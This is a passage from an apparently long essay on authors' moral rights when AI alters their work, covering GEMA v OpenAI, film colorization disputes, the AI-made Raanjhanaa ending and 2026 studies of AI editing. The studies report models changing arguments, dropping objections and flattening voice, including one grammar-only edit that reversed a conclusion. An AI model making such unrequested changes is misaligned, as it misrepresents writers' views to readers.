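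A misleading summary might still count as "other derogatory action", because it changes what people believe an author wrote without altering the text, somewhat as *The Iron Curtain* changed what Shostakovich's music seemed to support. A French court might accept the comparison, but a British court probably wouldn't, because the UK statute requires a treatment of the work itself. An author may therefore have a weaker claim when a model rewrites every sentence than when it changes a few words, even though the full rewrite can do more damage to the meaning.

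### The author's name and private use

Article 6bis treats the right to claim authorship as separate from the right of integrity, and nothing in it makes the right of integrity depend on the author's name appearing. In practice, though, a changed text can hurt a writer's reputation only if readers know, or can work out, who wrote it. Harm to honour depends less on an audience, and French law doesn't require harm to either reputation or honour. An author whose anonymous short story was crudely rewritten by AI would have a real claim under French law but a weak one under UK law.

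When a person's byline appears on a text that a model largely composed, the right against false attribution may be more useful than the right of integrity. British law forbids attributing a work to someone who didn't write it. The singer Dorothy Squires relied on an earlier version of this rule against the *News of the World*, which had printed a first-person article under her name that a journalist had put together from an interview. In 1972 the Court of Appeal upheld the jury's award of £100 for false attribution, along with a much larger sum for libel. Squires didn't need to show that anyone had distorted a work of hers, since she hadn't written one.

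In most systems, private use rarely infringes the right of integrity. The UK right applies to literary works only when someone publishes the derogatory version commercially, performs it in public or communicates it to the public. A reader who asks a chatbot for a three-sentence summary of a long article and reads it alone therefore doesn't infringe the right. German law can go further and protect works in private homes. In 1912 Germany's highest court ruled against a householder who had commissioned a mural of sirens for a staircase and then had the naked figures painted over to look clothed. But visitors could see that mural and it was the only copy, unlike a summary on one person's phone.

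### GEMA v OpenAI

A Munich court issued the first major European judgment on altered text from a chatbot in November 2025. GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" with web search switched off. The answers contained parts of the real lyrics, often mixed with lines the model had made up. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus exactly and then invented a first verse.

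Munich Regional Court I largely upheld the copyright claims in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). It found that the models had memorized the lyrics during training and that both the memorized versions and the answers were unauthorized copies. The invented lines were no defence, because the test was whether the creative elements of the original remained recognizable. For "Männer", by Herbert Grönemeyer, four opening lines totalling 15 words were enough.

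The court also held that the quotation exception didn't cover OpenAI. It reasoned that a quotation must serve a purpose, such as explaining a statement or defending an opinion, and that a model can't engage with a work in this way. The court looked for the lyricists' creative choices in the output, but did not attribute any purpose to the model itself.

GEMA lost its claim that ChatGPT had falsely attributed altered lyrics to the original lyricists. It had based the claim mainly on the general right of personality, which protects a person's dignity and identity in German law. For two of the nine songs, the court found that ChatGPT had named the bands that performed them, not the lyricists. For the rest, it held that the right applies when someone credits a person with another's work, as a forger does by signing a painting "Emil Nolde", but that these lyrics were still recognizable adaptations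 of the lyricists' own songs. The court added that the attribution affected only the lyricists' professional lives, where German law protects personality less strongly, and hadn't exposed them to anything as serious as stigma or social exclusion.

GEMA's fallback claim relied on a section of the copyright statute that lets authors decide how they are credited on their work. The court found no scope for this claim because it had already forbidden OpenAI to use the altered lyrics at all. It explained that an order to remove only the author's name matters when authors must tolerate an altered version or are willing to let it circulate.

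The case therefore doesn't show that the right of integrity fails against AI output. Section 14 of the German copyright act allows authors to forbid distortions that endanger their legitimate interests in a work. LG München I expressly left open whether the altered lyrics were such distortions, since GEMA had already won its injunction on another ground. The reasoning does make the line between distortion and personality claims important. If a model changes a text but leaves it recognizable, the author's natural complaint is distortion. If the original is no longer recognizable but the text still carries the author's name, the author can again invoke the right of personality.

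OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to Hitz's *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the case as under appeal on 19 August 2026.

### User, provider or publisher

Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that OpenAI argued users were responsible for the lyrics because they wrote the prompts. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and caused the memorization, while the prompts were simple questions that dictated none of the content. The court accepted that control could pass to a user who provokes a particular output. It also held that OpenAI could not rely on the private copying exception, which covers only natural persons.

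That reasoning applies less well to editing. In GEMA's tests the model supplied the protected text, whereas someone who wants an edit usually pastes the text in. A user who pastes in a whole article and asks for an angrier version has shaped the result much more than one who asks for a song's lyrics. But if the user asked only for comma fixes and the model reversed a conclusion, it is much harder to say that the user controlled the change. The Munich judgment doesn't address this situation, and a court could reasonably hold the provider responsible for the reversal and the user responsible for publishing it.

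Liability for violating the right of integrity usually depends on publication. Under the British rule, a person infringes by publishing the derogatory version, whatever tool produced it, so a magazine that prints a distorted short story can't defend itself by blaming the model. The director of *Raanjhanaa* likewise aimed his complaint at the company that released his film with an AI-made ending. A platform that automatically summarizes its users' posts is in the weakest position, because it picks the source, writes the instruction and shows the result to the public. It has at least as much control as OpenAI had over the lyrics. The EU AI Act's exception for routine editing doesn't protect such a company against an author's claim, because it concerns when AI output needs a label.

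A doctor might write on her website that a drug "may help some patients", and a health portal might publish an AI-edited version under her name saying that it "helps patients". In France she could object because the sentence misstates her view. A Canadian judge who followed *Snow* would ask whether her objection was reasonable, and other doctors could testify that it was. In England she would need evidence that the change harmed her standing, perhaps from colleagues who had read it and thought her careless. In the United States the Visual Artists Rights Act wouldn't cover her, but she could sue for copyright infringement if she hadn't licensed the edit. The portal would be the obvious defendant in each country.

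### Should the right go further?

The law professor Amy Adler makes the best-known case against the right of integrity in *Against Moral Rights* (2009). She argues that the right endangers the art it is meant to protect, because it lets the first artist veto what later artists and owners do. She also argues that it relies on a picture of the artwork as the sacred expression of one person, which many artists have spent decades attacking. Jake and Dinos Chapman, for example, drew the heads of clowns and puppies on a set of Goya's *Disasters of War* etchings and exhibited the result as their own work, which a strong, perpetual right of integrity could forbid.

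Adler writes about visual art, where changing the only original destroys something. Her argument is in one respect stronger for text, because an AI rewrite normally leaves the source available. But her best examples involve a second artist who has something to say and signs the new work. A portal that automatically strengthens a claim in a doctor's article and leaves her name on it isn't making art, and requiring it to stop would do little harm to anyone's creative freedom.

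The right would be difficult to extend in American law. Bambauer and Woods stress how hostile the United States has been to moral rights, and that hostility is evident in the judges' opinions in *Gilliam* and the narrow terms of the 1990 Act. The US Copyright Office reviewed the subject in 2019 and saw no need for a general moral-rights statute. Free speech is a large part of the reason. If authors could sue over any summary they thought unfair, politicians and companies could use the right against critics who had summarized them accurately but unkindly.

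Henry Hansmann and Marina Santilli gave an economic argument for the right in 1997. Each work by an artist also advertises the artist's other works, so a buyer who disfigures one painting can lower the value of paintings that other people own. The buyer has no reason to consider that loss, and a right of integrity gives the artist a way to prevent it. The argument applies fairly directly to writers. A publisher that makes an article more sensational keeps the income from the extra clicks, while the writer loses readers' trust in everything else she has published.

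Roberta Rosenthal Kwall, another American legal scholar, defends the right by arguing that a work carries a meaning and message personal to its author. Her argument is close to Hirsch's defence of the author's meaning. In *The Soul of Creativity* (2010) she proposes a limited American version of the right, which would rely largely on public disclaimers instead of bans. Under such a rule, the Chapmans could still draw on their Goyas, and people could publish hostile summaries as long as they didn't pass them off as the author's own words.

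Judge Gurfein would have accepted much the same remedy for Monty Python, and the Munich court described removing the author's name as the milder option for authors who must tolerate a changed version. A label suits AI rewriting well because it costs a publisher almost nothing. But it would not help the doctor much if the portal's readers had already acted on the stronger claim, or if other sites had copied the sentence without the label.

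## Colorized films and the AI-made ending of Raanjhanaa

In the late 1980s, American film directors fought the owners of old black-and-white films over colorization. The owners argued that the original still existed, that they had paid for it, and that the public preferred the new version. The directors argued that the result misrepresented the person whose name was on it. The same arguments come up when someone rewrites a text with AI. In 2025 the Indian company Eros used AI to give the film *Raanjhanaa* a happy ending, and the company and the film's director had much the same argument about the change of plot.

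### How colorization worked and what it earned

Lodto (2002), in *The Questionable Morality of Colourising Movies*, traces computer colorization to Wilson Markle, who first used it in 1970 on Apollo footage of the moon. Technicians copied a film onto videotape, then added colour frame by frame. According to Mental Floss' *‘Colorizers’*, this took up to eight weeks and cost between $180,000 and $250,000 per film. The original greys stayed underneath and dulled the new colours, and the critic Vincent Canby thought the result looked like "a tinted Victorian postcard".

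Black-and-white film doesn't record the colour of a dress, so colorizers had to choose one. In a 1987 letter to Congress, the actor James Stewart wrote that the colorizers of *It's a Wonderful Life* had dressed a character named Violet in violet. He called this an obvious visual pun that the director, Frank Capra, "never would have considered".

The best-known colorizer was Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. He bought the MGM studio in 1985 and soon sold it back, but he kept its library of 3,650 films, which cost him $1.2 billion. He chose between 60 and 100 of them to colorize. "The last time I checked, I owned the films," he said in 1986, adding that any he showed on television would be in color.

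Colorizing films was profitable at first. The first twelve earned Turner an average of $900,000 each from one-year licences to television stations, at least 3.6 times the cost of colouring them. On video, a distributor sold 46,000 copies of a Shirley Temple compilation in black and white and 1.2 million in colour. *It's a Wonderful Life*, which Hal Roach Studios had colorized before Turner acquired it, sold 5,000 copies in black and white and 80,000 in colour. The colour version sold for three times the price, so it brought in roughly 48 times as much. Capra had agreed to the colorization before changing his mind.

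### The directors' objections and the Senate hearing

John Huston was among the first to complain. Caslon's *colorizations and circuses* quotes him comparing his decision not to shoot *The Maltese Falcon* in colour to the way "a sculptor chooses between clay, bronze or marble". Turner answered that more directors of the period would have used colour if it had been widely available. Richard Brooks replied that he had shot *In Cold Blood* (1967), about a real murder and the hanging of the killers, in black and white against the studio's wishes. He also warned that owners who could add "candy colors" could "decide to take out the last scene, too", because some viewers might not want to watch a man hang.

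The critic Roger Ebert wrote that in *Casablanca*, Ingrid Bergman's face seems to be in shadow when the audience doubts her motives and grows clearer as they come to understand her. He explained that the pinks and tans of the colorized version reduce the contrast between light and dark, so the lighting reveals less about her character.

In May 1987 a Senate subcommittee heard arguments for and against colorization. The Los Angeles Times' *Colorization Gets a Senate Hearing* reports that Woody Allen proposed letting living directors decide for themselves. If a director had died, a film that people knew in black and white would stay that way. Sydney Pollack said the issue was the director's right to choose, whichever version looked better. "Black-and-white photography is not color photography with the color removed," he said. Ginger Rogers said color left her feeling "painted up like a birthday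 cake", and that studios had spent years developing an appearance for her that worked on black-and-white film.

Roger Mayer, the president of Turner Entertainment, answered that the company had bought its rights "fair and square". He said the filmmakers had been paid, usually well, and hadn't returned the money when a film flopped. He added that the colour version of *The Maltese Falcon* had drawn five times as many viewers in six months as the original had in ten years. Buddy Young of Color Systems Technology, which coloured films for Turner, accused the directors of elitism for wanting to impose their taste on millions of viewers.

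The subcommittee's chairman, Patrick Leahy, asked how colorizing a film differed from adapting a book into a film. Pollack replied that the film of a book is a completely new work and is clearly labeled as an adaptation. A colorized *Maltese Falcon* was still supposed to be Huston's film.

### What Congress did

The directors wanted a legal right to approve changes, but Congress instead passed the National Film Preservation Act of 1988, which required anyone distributing a colorized version of a film on the new National Film Registry to label it. The Library of Congress could add up to 25 films to the registry each year. Mental Floss writes that the hoped-for labelling law never materialized, which is true of the broader scheme the industry had lobbied for but overlooks this Act. The first 25 films, named in 1989, included *Casablanca* and *The Maltese Falcon*, which Turner could keep showing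 in colour as long as it told viewers about the change.

In March 1989 the US Copyright Office published a report, *Technological Alterations to Motion Pictures*. It found a "meritorious public purpose" in protecting the integrity of films, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorization Debate Takes On a New Hue*. But the law it recommended would cover only future films, so it would not have protected those in Turner's library. The report also counted most of a director's collaborators as authors, including cinematographers, editors and actors. Elliot Silverstein of the Directors Guild still welcomed the report, but dismissed the part about collaborators. "Colorization was never the issue," he said; the guild objected to changes made without the film-makers' permission. The studios' trade association preferred to leave the matter to collective bargaining, and Congress never passed a moral-rights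 law for films.

Turner Entertainment planned to colorize *Citizen Kane*, but reviewed Orson Welles's agreements with the studio RKO and found provisions that a court might read as requiring his estate's permission. It dropped the plan in February 1989 because of those provisions, the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989) reported.

Colorization then declined for commercial reasons. Ratings fell once the novelty wore off, and both major American colorizing firms went bankrupt. In *The Politics of Nostalgia*, Watkins (2021) counts 24 classic studio titles that owners colorized in the 1980s, far fewer than Turner had planned. In 1994 he launched Turner Classic Movies, a channel that showed the MGM library in black and white.

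### Huston v La Cinq

Huston died in August 1987. The following summer, the French channel La Cinq announced that it would show a colorized version of his 1950 crime film *The Asphalt Jungle* on 26 June. His children sued, along with Ben Maddow, who co-wrote the screenplay with him.

They won an emergency order on 24 June, and an appeal court confirmed it the next day. The government described both rulings in *Question écrite n° 154*, its reply to Hermier, a member of parliament. The first judge said that an emergency court couldn't settle whether colour harms a black-and-white film, but that it could prevent imminent damage. He thought the broadcast might cause irreparable damage because directors who work in black and white take particular care over contrast. La Cinq had offered to show the original later the same evening and to host a debate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's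 *The uncolorized truth* (1988), but the courts still blocked the broadcast.

In November a Paris court ruled for the heirs after a fuller hearing. Deseret News' *Hollywood directors hail French ruling on colorization* (1988) reported the court's reasoning that Turner might own the film, but nobody could maintain that his company had directed it. The appeal court reversed the ruling in 1989. Huston's contract gave the studio all his copyrights and stated that he would have no claim to authorship or moral rights. Quimbee's *Huston v. Société Turner Entertainment* explains that the appeal judges thought US law governed the case and that they had no authority to disregard the contract.

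France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision on 28 May 1991. It held that French law protects a work's integrity wherever the work was first released, and that its creator holds this right simply by having created it. Since French law doesn't let authors transfer the right, Huston's contract could not remove it. *Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law* points out that the central question in 1991 was who could claim to be the author. Under American rules the author was the studio, and Huston's heirs would have had no moral rights to defend. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem about whether colour distorts a film.

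That question went back to an appeal court in Versailles, and sources differ on the dates of the final decision and the damages. Caslon reports damages of 600,000 francs, about $74,000 from Turner and $37,000 from La Cinq, as part of the 1991 ruling, and dandi.media also dates them to 1991. Keyframe dates the final decision to 1996, but the citation for the Versailles Court of Appeal's *Turner Entertainment Co. v. Huston* (1994) gives 19 December 1994. The damages were most likely awarded in that ruling too. The title of Geller (1991), *French High Court Remands Huston Colorization Case*, indicates that the Cour de cassation sent the case back instead of finishing it. Caslon's dollar figures also imply a rate of 5.4 francs to the dollar, which fits December 1994 better than May 1991, when a dollar bought about 5.8.

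An Italian court later ruled similarly for Fred Zinnemann, after a television network showed his 1944 film *The Seventh Cross* in colour. In 2005 the court ordered the network to pay damages and destroy its colorized copies. It reasoned in part that Technicolor had been available in 1944, so Zinnemann had chosen black and white. Neither judgment applied in the United States, where an owner could still show both films in colour.

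### If the original survives, has anyone lost anything?

Philosophers took up the dispute while the French case was still in the courts. James O. Young began the exchange with *In defence of colourization* (1988), which distinguished works that exist in a single object, such as paintings, from works that exist in many copies, such as novels and films. He argued that drawing a moustache on a Leonardo portrait he had bought would be wrong even if it improved the picture, but drawing one on a reproduction would harm nobody. He compared colorization to drawing on the reproduction, because colorizers worked on a videotape copy and left the master print alone.

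Lodto objects that the work is what appears on the screen, not the print in its can, and that an audience watching the colorized version sees only that version. This seems too quick, because the same audience could watch the original on another night, and La Cinq's viewers could have watched it an hour or two later. A better objection is that a surviving print is not much use if nobody shows it. Turner had said that his films would appear on television in colour. In the 1980s most people could see a forty-year-old film only on television or on tape, so the original would have survived mainly for archivists.

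Colorization often helped originals survive, because a colorizer needs a good print and Turner paid for large restorations. By the time he gave up on colorizing *Citizen Kane*, his company had already restored a negative that would produce first-rate black-and-white prints. According to Van Camp's *Colorization Revisited* (2004), buyers could no longer get *Casablanca* in colour by 2004. Young's argument held up better than the directors expected, though partly because colorized films stopped being profitable.

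### Ownership and the viewer's choice

Turner was right that he owned the films under American law, and even a hostile 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Color Them Angry*, accepted this. Reason's *Color Me Blue* went further and argued that a ban would destroy the property rights of the studios and investors who take the risk of making films. It compared film-makers to painters, who have little say over how a museum displays their pictures. But displaying a picture, even badly, doesn't change it, so the comparison wouldn't justify repainting one.

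Mayer's point about pay is stronger, and it applies to much commissioned writing. A company that has paid for a report may reasonably expect to cut it, update it or throw it away. But paying for the work doesn't by itself entitle the company to present its own choices as the writer's. The *Citizen Kane* decision also shows that an owner has only the rights the contract grants. Welles had unusual bargaining power when he signed, but most directors of the time took what the studio offered and couldn't have negotiated over a process that didn't exist yet.

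The sales figures support Buddy Young's claim that many people wanted colour. They don't show that viewers chose it over black and white on equal terms, because stations preferred colour for the extra advertising it sold. Sony later gave viewers a real choice by including both versions on its Three Stooges DVDs. The director Sam Raimi still objected that only a film's director should make such an interpretation. Van Camp thinks including the original largely answers his objection, because viewers can then tell what the film-makers did and judge them on it.

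American courts have not treated viewers' wishes as decisive either. A Utah company, CleanFlicks, cut the sex, violence and swearing from Hollywood films and sold the edited versions to customers who knew what they were buying. In 2006 a federal judge ruled against the company. The studios owned the copyrights and opposed the cuts, so copyright law, which had let Turner change films he owned, stopped CleanFlicks from changing theirs.

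### What the colour did to the film

In *Colourization ill-defended* (1990), Levinson replied to Young that adding color changes a film's mood and so interferes with what the film expresses. Flo Leibowitz developed the point a year later, arguing that a colorized film is the old film with extra visual information its maker never intended, not a new work of art. Ebert's remarks on Bergman's face are a good example of what both had in mind.

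Young conceded most of this in a second article. He agreed that a colorized film may no longer convey what its maker expressed, but he doubted that this made it wrong. He pointed out that musicians arrange old pieces for modern instruments all the time and nobody complains. Lodto answers with the example of a record company that offered a prize in 1928 for completing Schubert's *Unfinished* Symphony and dropped the plan after musicians protested. The two examples show that custom varies with the kind of change, so custom alone can't settle whether a new kind is acceptable. Young's comparison is also weak for a reason Lodto doesn't mention: a concert programme normally names the arranger, so listeners don't attribute the changes to the composer.

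It is harder to establish whether black and white was a choice at all. Brooks could prove that it was, and Zinnemann had a good case. But studios often used black-and-white film because it was cheaper, and a director of low-budget westerns in 1940 probably never discussed it. It would be odd to say that colour contradicts a decision nobody made. Even without choosing the film stock, though, such a director may have chosen to light every scene for shades of grey.

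Pollack's remark to the Senate is close to Levinson's distinction between intending a meaning and intending a kind of work. If black-and-white cinema is a medium of its own, as Pollack thought, adding colour moves the film into another category, much as printing a poem as prose would. A viewer can still follow the story but will judge the images by the wrong standards.

### The director's name on the result

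Viewers choose films by the director's name and judge the director by what they see. Crediting Huston on a colorized film therefore attributes somebody else's colours to him. Young argued in his second article that if anyone damages film-makers' reputations, the "entertainment industry" does, not the colorizers, but Turner was a large part of that industry.

Between 1968 and 1999, Hollywood directors whose film had been ruined by a studio could have their credit changed to "Alan Smithee", a made-up name. This protected the director's reputation without restricting the film's owner, although studios sometimes used contracts to stop directors from disowning a film. A false name wouldn't have helped Huston much, since he was already widely known as the director of *The Maltese Falcon*, and Turner wanted the film because it was famous.

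The false attribution argument depends less on taste than the directors' other arguments. It applies even if the colours are beautiful, and nobody has to prove that the mood has changed. It also supports a smaller remedy than the French heirs obtained. If false attribution is the wrong, a clear label removes most of it, which is roughly what Congress decided in 1988. The heirs wanted to keep viewers from seeing the film in colour at all, and for that they needed French law, which gives weight to the author's wishes.

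### A living hero in Raanjhanaa

Brooks's warning about the last scene came true in India. In Aanand L. Rai's 2013 Hindi film *Raanjhanaa*, Kundan, a young man in Varanasi, loves a woman named Zoya. He exposes the false identity of the man she wants to marry, which leads to that man's death. Kundan spends the rest of the film trying to make amends, until he is fatally injured at a political rally in a plot that Zoya has gone along with. On 1 August 2025, Eros re-released the Tamil version, *Ambikapathy*, with a new ending made with the help of AI. Kundan dies in the original but is alive at the end of the new version (Pillai, 2025).

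Rai disowned the new version on Instagram. He called it an "abject betrayal" and wrote that nobody had consulted him, the writer, the actors or the crew, according to ThePrint's *Raanjhanaa director Aanand Rai doesn't approve of AI happy ending version* (2025). Particle.news' *Eros Keeps AI-Edited Raanjhanaa in Theaters Despite Filmmakers’ Lawsuit* reported that Dhanush, who plays Kundan, also denounced the ending as an unauthorized breach of the film-makers' vision. Rai isn't against the technology and has tested AI tools himself for editing, dubbing, colour grading and even alternate storytelling, according to Eastern Eye's *Aanand L Rai’s AI experiments trigger industry debate*. Like Silverstein, he objects to the lack of consent.

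Eros replied that it held complete rights to the film. Its group chief executive, Pradeep Dwivedi, called the new version "a creative reimagining, not a replacement" and compared it to anniversary editions and alternate cuts. He said the company had clearly presented it as an alternate, "AI-enhanced" version.

### Who counts as the author in India

Huston's heirs won because French law treated Huston as an author of his film. Rai would have trouble claiming that status in India, where section 2(d) of the Copyright Act makes the author of a film its producer, the person who takes the initiative and responsibility for making it. Section 57 protects authors against distortions that harm their honour or reputation, even after they have sold their economic rights, but the Act doesn't count directors as authors. SpicyIP's *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025) cites two cases in which directors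 failed for similar reasons. In *Ramesh Sippy* (2013), the Bombay court held that the contract governed the parties' rights. In *Sartaj Singh Pannu* (2015), the Delhi judge acknowledged the director's contribution but said he couldn't extend moral rights to someone the statute leaves out. A 2010 proposal to make the principal director a joint author never became law.

Eros also relies on waivers of moral rights in its contracts. The waiver may not matter much for Rai, since he probably has no moral rights in the film to waive. SpicyIP calls his claim a "non-starter" and adds that he hasn't alleged harm to his reputation. He objects to a change in the story's meaning, and SpicyIP cites Barthes to argue that no single person owns that meaning. This argument is weaker than it seems, because viewers can disagree about what Kundan's death means only if they have seen him die.

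The screenwriter may be in a better position than the director. A screenplay is a literary work, and Indian law treats the writer of a literary work as its author. Himanshu Sharma, who wrote *Raanjhanaa*, could in principle argue under section 57 that the new ending distorts his script, but he would have to show harm to his honour or reputation and deal with any waiver he had signed. Maddow was in a similar position in the French case, where he sued as a writer alongside the director's family.

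No court seems to have ruled on the ending itself. Particle.news reported in 2025 that Rai and Dhanush were looking for a way to block it in court, and that Eros had filed its own case under the Companies Act's provisions on mismanagement. The latest known lawsuit is about another of Rai's films, *Tere Ishk Mein*. In January 2026 Eros sued Rai and his company in the Bombay High Court for 84 crore rupees (840 million), alleging that they promoted the film as a "spiritual sequel" to *Raanjhanaa* without permission, according to Film Information's *Eros Files Rs. 84-Crore Copyright Suit Against Aanand L. Rai* (2026). The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai Addresses ₹84 Crore Lawsuit Filed By Eros* (2026) reported Rai's response that in business "such things keep happening".

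Eros's suit objects that Rai used the film's reputation for a story the company hadn't approved. Rai had earlier made the same complaint about Eros. Indian law may well treat the two complaints differently because Eros owns the film.

### Changing the plot instead of the colour

Eros still has a fair defence, because the original 2013 film survives and the company says it isn't replacing it. But viewers of a colorized film usually know, or can guess from its age, that it used to be black and white. A newcomer who sees Kundan alive can't tell from the scene that he was supposed to die. The film critic Ramesh Bala thought the re-release would mostly attract fans of Dhanush who were five or six in 2013. Those viewers are the least likely to notice the change unless someone tells them.

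A label can explain a changed plot better than it can explain changed colours. Viewers can learn nearly everything about the alteration from six words, "In the original, the hero dies", but no on-screen text can convey how Bergman's face looked in shadow. The label "AI-enhanced" doesn't make clear that the plot has changed, since it could equally describe a sharper picture or cleaner sound.

Eros has a stronger legal argument from ownership than Turner had in France, because Indian law names the producer as the author of a film. By that rule, Eros was revising its own work, as Auden did when he changed "or" to "and". But Auden had written the original line, while Eros counts as the author because it initiated the film, regardless of who decided that Kundan should die. Legal authorship helps settle who may sue, but it is a poor guide to whose intention a film expresses.

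Dwivedi's comparison with alternate cuts has a similar gap. A director's cut normally restores a director's decisions, and a re-edit usually rearranges footage that the cast and crew shot, but here software added material they didn't shoot. Ginger Rogers complained about colours added to a performance she had given, while the new ending shows Dhanush's character in a scene Dhanush never agreed to play.

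The directors' argument about expression is much stronger for *Raanjhanaa*. Young could say that a colorized *Asphalt Jungle* tells the same story in a different mood, but the new ending of *Raanjhanaa* changes the story itself, and with it the film's judgement of its hero. Kundan has caused a man's death, and in Rai's version he dies for it. If he survives, viewers may reasonably conclude that his devotion has earned him forgiveness. Turner's reply that film-makers would have used colour if they could doesn't apply here either. Rai could just as easily have let the hero live in 2013, and killing the romantic lead of a popular film is hardly a default choice.

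Young's worry that a ban would prevent new works supports Eros's case a little more than it supported Turner's. Leibowitz could call a colorized film the old film with extra information, but a new ending is at least new storytelling, and people have written alternative endings to famous stories for centuries. Tanselle would probably call the new ending a vertical revision, which turns one work into another. If so, Eros should present the re-edited film as a separate work, with its own title and a credit for whoever devised the ending. Pollack told Leahy that film-makers do this when they adapt a book.

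Bala concluded that film-makers should put a clause in their contracts forbidding creative changes with AI unless they approve. Welles's contract gave *Citizen Kane* similar protection, although it was written before anyone had thought of colorization.

### Four questions for an altered work

Van Camp proposed four principles for judging changes to works of art. People object less when a living artist approves the change, when the artist couldn't have known of the alternative, when the artist made the change, and when a label identifies it. Her first and third principles both concern the author's agreement, and an author who has read a change and agreed to it has little to complain about. When the author hasn't agreed, the two film disputes suggest these questions:

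1. Does the original stay available to the people who see the new version?
2. Does the new version disclose the change clearly enough for them to know what is different?
3. Was the changed feature the author's choice, or did it come from habit, cost or somebody else?
4. Whose name does the result carry?

These questions apply to text with small adjustments. On the first, a website that puts an AI rewrite next to the original article does better than one that overwrites its archive. On the second, the label "edited with AI" is about as informative as "AI-enhanced", because it covers both a corrected comma and a reversed conclusion. The third is often the hardest for an editor who has only the text, which doesn't show whether the writer chose "perhaps" with care or typed it without thinking. If a change could alter a claim, it is safer to assume that the writer meant the word.

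A good answer to one question doesn't always make up for a bad answer to another. Scott Shambaugh's blog post stayed online while Ars Technica attributed invented sentences to him, so anyone could have compared it with the article. But the article replaced his words, presented the replacements as direct quotations from him, and didn't disclose the change.

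## How AI editing changes argument and voice

Eros deliberately changed the ending of *Raanjhanaa*, but people who ask a chatbot to improve an essay usually want to keep their conclusion. Three studies published in 2026 help show whether they can. When asked to improve or rewrite a text, models changed much of its wording and pushed different writers' texts in the same direction. They changed far less when asked only to fix the grammar. How often they changed the argument itself is less clear, because most of the evidence on that is indirect.

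### Essays that stop taking sides

Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They picked 45 at random to write alone. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Twenty-eight of them were light users, who refused to let the model write for them or mostly asked it for arguments and comments. The remaining 27 were heavy users, who had it produce roughly 40% or more of the text.

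Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone were neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays fail to convey what their writers thought, but the trial can't quite establish this. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm view about money may be more inclined to let a model do the writing. The questionnaire before the essay asked about AI and writing habits but not money, so there is no record of what participants believed at the start. Some may also have become less sure after reading the model's arguments,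 which would be an ordinary change of mind.

The heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone drew more on their own experience. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up elsewhere, so the statistics presumably came from the model.

### The objections that disappeared

A second experiment tested how AI edits drafts that people wrote without it. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the piece. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked each model for five kinds of revision, from a grammar fix to an expansion of the essay's ideas. This let them compare each model's revision with the student's own.

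The researchers turned every draft into an embedding (a list of numbers) and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way, in various directions. The models' edits moved them much further and nearly all in the same direction, into a part of the map where no student's essay had been. Completion and expansion moved essays the most, as one would expect, since both add new material.

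One student's paragraph on self-driving cars listed arguments for and against them, granted that "both sides make valid points", and then supported the cars. The student's objections were that the cars don't eliminate accidents, that the technology has a learning curve, that other industries would lose money, and that the cars can't always make a decision. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini kept the benefits mostly intact but reduced the four objections to an admission that "the technology is imperfect" and needs development and regulation. It also cut the remark about valid points.

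The revised paragraph still supports self-driving cars, so checking only which side it takes would not reveal a problem. But the student originally seemed to have listened to the opponents, and the new version sounds like an advocate. An opinion editor might have made the same cut, and a general revision allows many changes. That defense doesn't apply to the edit that reversed another student's comparison, because it was supposed to fix only grammar.

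Abdulhai and colleagues believe the models steered the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They base this on a qualitative reading of examples, from which we can't determine how many of the 86 conclusions changed. We can't determine this from the map either, because more formal wording can also change where an essay appears on it.

Their third study compared 18,000 peer reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference, two for each of 9,000 papers. Detection software had classed one review in each pair as human-written and the other as AI-written. The AI reviews mentioned clarity as a strength 32% less often and reproducibility more than twice as often. They also gave higher scores. The abstract puts the difference at a full point, but the averages in the results differ by only 0.3 points (4.43 and 4.13 on a ten-point scale). Since no drafts by the reviewers exist, these figures are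 better evidence of what people let models write than of how well models preserve a text.

### From "can't" to "cannot"

A person writing about a break-up ended with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." OpenAI's GPT-5.4, asked to improve the story, changed this to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The edit keeps the facts but makes the writer sound calmer.

The example comes from *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), which tested how models rewrite personal stories. The 300 stories averaged 244 words and included transcribed interviews, Reddit posts and written recollections. In March 2026, van Nuenen gave them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three different prompts: improve the story while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply rewrite it. That produced 2,700 rewrites, which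 he scored on 13 markers of style. These are nine of them, with the average change under the first prompt:

| Marker | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Forms such as "can't" and "we'd" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | Words such as "I" and "my" | −9% |
| Function words | Small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" | −8% |
| Vocabulary diversity | How far a text runs before it starts repeating words | +53% |
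| Word length | Letters per word | +9% |
| Sentence length | Words per sentence | +7% |
| Commas | How often they occur | +67% |
| Dashes | How often they occur | +326% |
| Emotion words | Words associated with feelings | +14% |

The other four markers also measure how varied or repetitive a text's words and letter sequences are. All three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. The figure for dashes makes the change look larger than it was because most of the original stories had none, but the share of stories with at least one dash still rose from 26% to 72%.

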